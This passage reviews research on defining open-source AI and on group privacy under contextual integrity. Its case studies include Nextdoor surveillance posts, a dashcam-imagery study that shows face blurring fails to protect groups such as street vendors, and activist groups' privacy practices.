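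Two other papers offer less evidence. *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (2025), a study of 14 open language-model projects, repeats the nomadic finding as background without testing it. *How Usable Are Geospatial Foundation Models?* (2026) provides independent evidence from models that analyze data about the Earth. Only two of these models, Tessera and Prithvi, had an active community along with good documentation and tutorials.

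### What users want, and degrees of openness

Many members of r/LocalLLaMA cared more about having usable weights than about seeing how a developer made them. Some insisted that open source must include the training data, but those whom Lee and colleagues call pragmatists replied that hardly anyone could afford to retrain a large model. This complicates the argument that turnover makes process openness more valuable. Turnover may make it more valuable to auditors and researchers, even if most users aren't looking for it.

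The share of downloads going to models with disclosed and available training data also fell, from 79.3% in 2022 to 39% in 2025, according to Longpre and colleagues. These figures come from the most popular models, and a download doesn't prove that anyone used the model. Available data is just one part of process openness, so the share of downloads going to models that would pass the full test is probably lower.

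Nobel and colleagues divide openness much further. They separate an AI system into eight components, including data, weights, source code, system prompts and computing power, and argue that each can be more or less open. Unlike the two-part division, their scheme accounts for computing power. Even if a developer released everything else needed to reproduce a model, most people would lack the chips and electricity to do it. The two-part division is easier to apply, although the trouble with OrangeMix suggests that even two yes-or-no questions can be hard to answer.

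*One of Silicon Valley's Most Divisive Topics* (Paris, Guo and Moon, 2025), a study of 223 newspaper articles, cites Choksi and her co-authors for the point that the software definition of openness doesn't apply directly to AI. There is still no agreed replacement, and Mozilla's *A New Framework for Open Source AI* describes what meaningful openness requires as still under discussion.

### Regulation and risk

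The definition of an open model has legal consequences because the European Union's AI Act sets lighter transparency duties for openly licensed models. In the Hugging Face paper, Choksi and colleagues wrote that uncertainty over what counts as open under the Act makes a clear definition more urgent. They also called access to training data central to checking a model for copyright violations, privacy violations and bias.

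They noted that people might use open models for targeted phishing, disinformation, sexual images of children or the design of dangerous biological agents. They also noted benefits, such as letting outsiders inspect a model for flaws. They were wary of licenses that forbid harmful uses, and repeated a warning that such terms can become "governance theater", which protects the publisher from liability but does little to reduce harm.

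These are joint statements by three authors. The paper recommends only that people who discuss open AI say which kind of openness they mean. It does not propose a program for regulation, and it takes no position on whether governments should restrict the release of open models or on how likely the worst misuses are.

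## What does privacy mean for a group?

Choksi's privacy research deals with information that people expect to stay inside a group, or that outsiders collect about a group without asking. Much of it uses contextual integrity, a theory developed by her adviser, Helen Nissenbaum.

### Five parameters

To apply the theory, you describe a flow of information by five parameters: the sender, the recipient, the subject (whom the information is about), the type of information, and the terms on which it passes, which Nissenbaum calls the transmission principle. Then you compare the flow with the norms of its setting. A flow that breaks those norms violates privacy, even if the information was never secret.

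Suppose a woman posts in a closed neighborhood group that a teenager was trying the doors of parked cars, and describes his clothes. She is the sender, her neighbors are the recipients and the teenager is the subject. The type of information is his appearance and behavior, and the terms require posts to stay in the group. Another member then passes the post to the police. The subject and the information are the same, but the sender, recipient and terms have changed.

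Whether this is acceptable depends on the norms. Neighbors might welcome it after a string of thefts but object if the post was only a complaint. The teenager never agreed to the group's rules, so it is also unclear whose norms count.

### When the subject is a group

The teenager could at least complain on his own behalf. If the post had blamed "the boys from the shelter", it would have affected every boy there, including the ones who were asleep. *Privacy of Groups in Dense Street Imagery* (Franchi, Sandhaus and colleagues, 2025) traces this concern to Anton Vedder, who wrote in 1999 about "categorical privacy", which concerns people being judged by the features of a group. The paper also draws on *Group Privacy* (Taylor, Floridi and van der Sloot, 2017), which defines group privacy as a group's collective ability to control its personal and shared information.

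Members of a group, such as the closed neighborhood group, may want to keep what they tell one another from outsiders. People who share some feature, such as the boys from the shelter, may also want to stop outsiders from drawing conclusions about all of them.

Choksi led the paper *Privacy for Groups Online: Context Matters* (Choksi, Balso and colleagues, 2024), which she wrote with Nissenbaum and two others for a journal on human-computer interaction. Its subtitle is the basic position of contextual integrity.

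The main difficulty is that a group may have no agreed boundary and nobody entitled to consent for it. A closed online group has a member list and usually a moderator, but permission to run a forum isn't obviously permission to give its posts to the police. The boys from the shelter have no moderator, and "people who look like that" have neither a moderator nor a member list.

Asking everyone separately doesn't solve this, because one person's consent can expose the others. *How To Think About End-To-End Encryption and AI* (2024) makes a similar point, that leaving the final decision to each individual may not account for all the interests at stake. One proposal it describes would let people set their privacy preferences once and carry them across the internet. They would have much less to click through, but each person would still decide only for themselves.

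Choksi has also studied individual consent. *Regaining Trust* (Sandhaus, Choksi and Ju, 2024) reports a study in which 42 car users with long-term health conditions or disabilities tried three ways of signing up for camera-based health monitoring in cars. They found a step-by-step explanation the least creepy, and trusted how it would use their data more than they did with a design that nudged them to accept.

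### Neighbors and strangers on Nextdoor

Users of the neighborhood network Nextdoor must verify their address to get full access, and the company encourages them to use their real names. *Under the (Neighbor)hood* (2024) examines how people in Atlanta use it to watch and report on those around them. Choksi and Marianne Aubin Le Quéré were equal first authors, and Grimmelmann was a co-author.

The team collected 54,180 public posts from March 2022 to March 2023. They kept posts with at least ten words and five reactions, then used a language model to pick out those close in meaning to 17 keywords about surveillance. They read the resulting 2,019 posts themselves and kept 1,537, from 365 neighborhoods. OpenAI's language model GPT-4 then tagged each post for features including topic, sentiment and calls for action. It agreed reasonably well with human taggers on all but two of the tags.

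About a third of the posts (34.3%) explicitly told neighbors to be on the lookout, and 10.1% described someone's appearance. The descriptions often fit too many people to identify anyone. One post, paraphrased in the paper, warned about two men hanging around behind a street, one of them dark-skinned with a beard and a blue shirt. Such a vague description makes the man harder to identify, but it also directs suspicion at other bearded, dark-skinned men who walk by. This harms a group whose members may never have heard of the post.

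The authors sorted the posts into incident reports, attempts to set community norms (such as a complaint about revving engines or thanks to a helpful police officer) and informative posts such as links to local news. They matched the posts to a 2018 map of gentrification in Atlanta. Posts from gentrifying neighborhoods tended to discuss specific crimes and use a neutral tone, while posts from exclusive neighborhoods tended to discuss shared concerns such as noise. The authors conclude that people disclose information about perceived outsiders most in gentrifying neighborhoods, especially over petty crimes.

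The data support this only weakly. No correlation is larger than 0.18, which would account for about 3% of the variation, and the method can't control for factors such as population and income. The "gentrifying" category also includes neighborhoods that the map lists as stable with moderate or mixed incomes, one of the more common classes in the city, so some of the result may come from places that are changing little. The paper acknowledges that the five-reaction minimum may favor inflammatory posts, and it covers only one city.

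The research itself created a new flow of information, because the posts now also went to researchers and OpenAI's model. The authors thought users probably expected some privacy within their neighborhood. To limit the harm, the team collected only posts visible to anyone, which is Nextdoor's default setting, and removed names and numbers before saving the posts. They anonymized another 226 posts by hand and paraphrased the examples they published. In the theory's terms, they changed the recipient and tried to make up for it by changing the type of information.

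Choksi and colleagues suggest that Nextdoor could detect and remove names and identity markers, and that communities could appoint moderators who reflect the neighborhood's diversity. Moderators would give residents a way to make rules together. They would help a stranger much less, because he has no say in choosing them and the paper doesn't propose anyone to speak for him.

### Blurred faces in street photographs

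Dense street imagery consists of street photographs taken often enough to show what people are doing. Most of it comes from cameras in cars. Google Street View's pictures of the same street may be years apart, while the New York dataset in Franchi and colleagues' study gained an average of 3,444 images every 15 minutes. Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance systems, reportedly has over 3 trillion images, while Google reported 220 billion for Street View in 2022.

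Companies usually blur faces and license plates in these pictures. The study tested whether blurring protects groups as well as individuals. Matt Franchi was the lead author. Choksi, the third of six authors, worked on the theory, the typology of groups and the first draft.

The team used 25,232,608 images from Nexar, a dashcam company that blurs whole pedestrians as well as faces. They ran a penetration test, a computer security method in which researchers attack a system to see how easily they can get in. They took the role of an authority, such as the police, looking for street food vendors and delivery workers. Many of these people are immigrants, and about 75% of the city's mobile food vendors have no permit.

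To find food trucks, the team first used Cambrian-13B, an AI model that answers questions about pictures, to check about 500,000 images. People reviewed 2,000 of the images in which the model detected a truck, and the team used those images to train a smaller and faster detector. The labeling took 4 hours, the training 44 and the search of the whole dataset 36. The detector flagged 196,183 images. At a stricter setting, 90% of its detections in a test were correct, but it found only half of the trucks.

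The team compared the strict detections with city records of food truck violations. The median violation was 127 feet from the nearest detection. This is limited evidence that the two match, because the team doesn't give the same distance for ordinary street corners, which might also be short in a busy district.

Cambrian also seems to have missed far more trucks than the authors' word "effective" suggests. They checked 200 of the images it classified as having no truck and found trucks in three, or 1.5%. But it classified 557,602 images as having no truck and only 2,903 as having one. If 1.5% is right, it missed about 8,400 images with trucks and found about 2,000, so it missed roughly 80%. Three images are too few for a reliable estimate, and an authority that wants to fine vendors doesn't need to find every truck.

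A bigger problem is that a truck isn't a person, and blurring faces doesn't hide it. The search for delivery workers is closer to what the paper set out to show. Cambrian did poorly with terms like "food delivery worker", so the team asked it to look for a bike rider with a box on their back. About 70% of the 500 positive answers they checked were right. The resulting map showed where riders gathered around lunchtime, mostly in Manhattan and parts of Brooklyn. The team also searched for nurses, protesters, police officers, dog owners and people who looked religious, but didn't report how accurate those searches were.

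So the experiments show that blurring leaves some groups easy to find, but they don't show it equally well for every group in the paper's typology, which has four kinds:

| Kind of group | What makes it a group | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Self-organized | A purpose or values that members chose to share | Protesters, religious congregations |
| Role-based | A job or social role | Nurses, construction workers, tourists |
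| Cluster | Being in the same place for a while | People in a line or at a crosswalk |
| Attribute-based | A trait, often one that people can't change | Age groups, ethnic groups, people with disabilities |

The typology is useful for the problem of consent, although the authors don't use it that way. A protest may have organizers, and nurses may have a union. Nobody can consent for the people at a crosswalk, who stop being a group when the light changes. An ethnic group lasts much longer, but it may have several organizations that claim to represent it and none that every member accepts.

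Franchi and colleagues judge whether a flow of information is appropriate, and don't say who may consent for any of these groups. A flow can therefore be wrong even if nobody was in a position to refuse it. This avoids the need for a representative, but somebody still has to know what the norms are.

The authors mostly rely on their own judgment here. They consider it appropriate for researchers to tell health authorities broadly where vendors work, but not to tell the police. But New York's health department issues the permits that most vendors lack, so this distinction might not reassure vendors much. The authors also approve of charities using the images to track the movement of homeless encampments and offer help, which the people living there may not want. They say that affected groups should have agency in how others collect and use their information, but don't explain who would exercise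 it.

To learn more about the norms, they recommend that researchers show people short scenarios that differ in one or more parameters and ask which flows are acceptable. That would be better than guessing, but the answer would depend a lot on whom the researchers asked, because most of the public could approve of a flow that vendors hate.

The other recommendations are more practical:

- Universities should review research on these datasets, because ordinary ethics boards often exempt it. An earlier dashcam study of police deployments got such an exemption.
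- Companies should share images only for a stated purpose and after a risk assessment, and researchers should build a database that records each use.
- Developers should design blurring tools that take account of the surroundings. A blurred figure in a neon vest at an intersection is still recognizable as a traffic officer, but blurring everything would make the images useless for planning crosswalks.

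Of these, only the limits on sharing would protect much against the adversary in the experiments, and they depend on companies being willing to refuse the police.

### Groups that make their own privacy rules

*Contextual Intent*, a newer paper by other researchers, looks at groups whose members know they belong. It reports interviews with 40 activists from 33 social movement groups in the United States. Groups without a hierarchy that did risky work took deliberate steps to protect their privacy, while hierarchical groups with low risks and little training tended not to think about it. A group can evidently set privacy rules without a leader entitled to consent for it. However, a member or adviser with technical knowledge often had a strong influence, so one person may really be making the group's decision.

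Members of a group can also want different levels of privacy. *Analyzing Privacy Dynamics within Groups using Gamified Auctions* (2025) found that people value the privacy of their picture differently when it is part of a group picture. Some adjusted to what the others wanted, but people tended to push for their own preference when the content mattered to them. The participants didn't know the other people in the picture, so friends might behave differently.

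*Trust and Friction* (2025), which cites Choksi's paper on online groups, applies contextual integrity to communities that govern themselves. It draws on 23 interviews about the Fediverse, a network of social media servers that different communities run under their own rules. A community's posts also travel to servers with other rules, so it has limited control over who receives them.

Sometimes the members don't know who the recipients are. In *Bot Among Us*, a survey of 374 people who use messaging services such as WhatsApp and Discord, many were unaware of chatbots in their group chats. These bots may be able to read the messages, and a group is unlikely to have agreed to share them with a bot its members haven't noticed.
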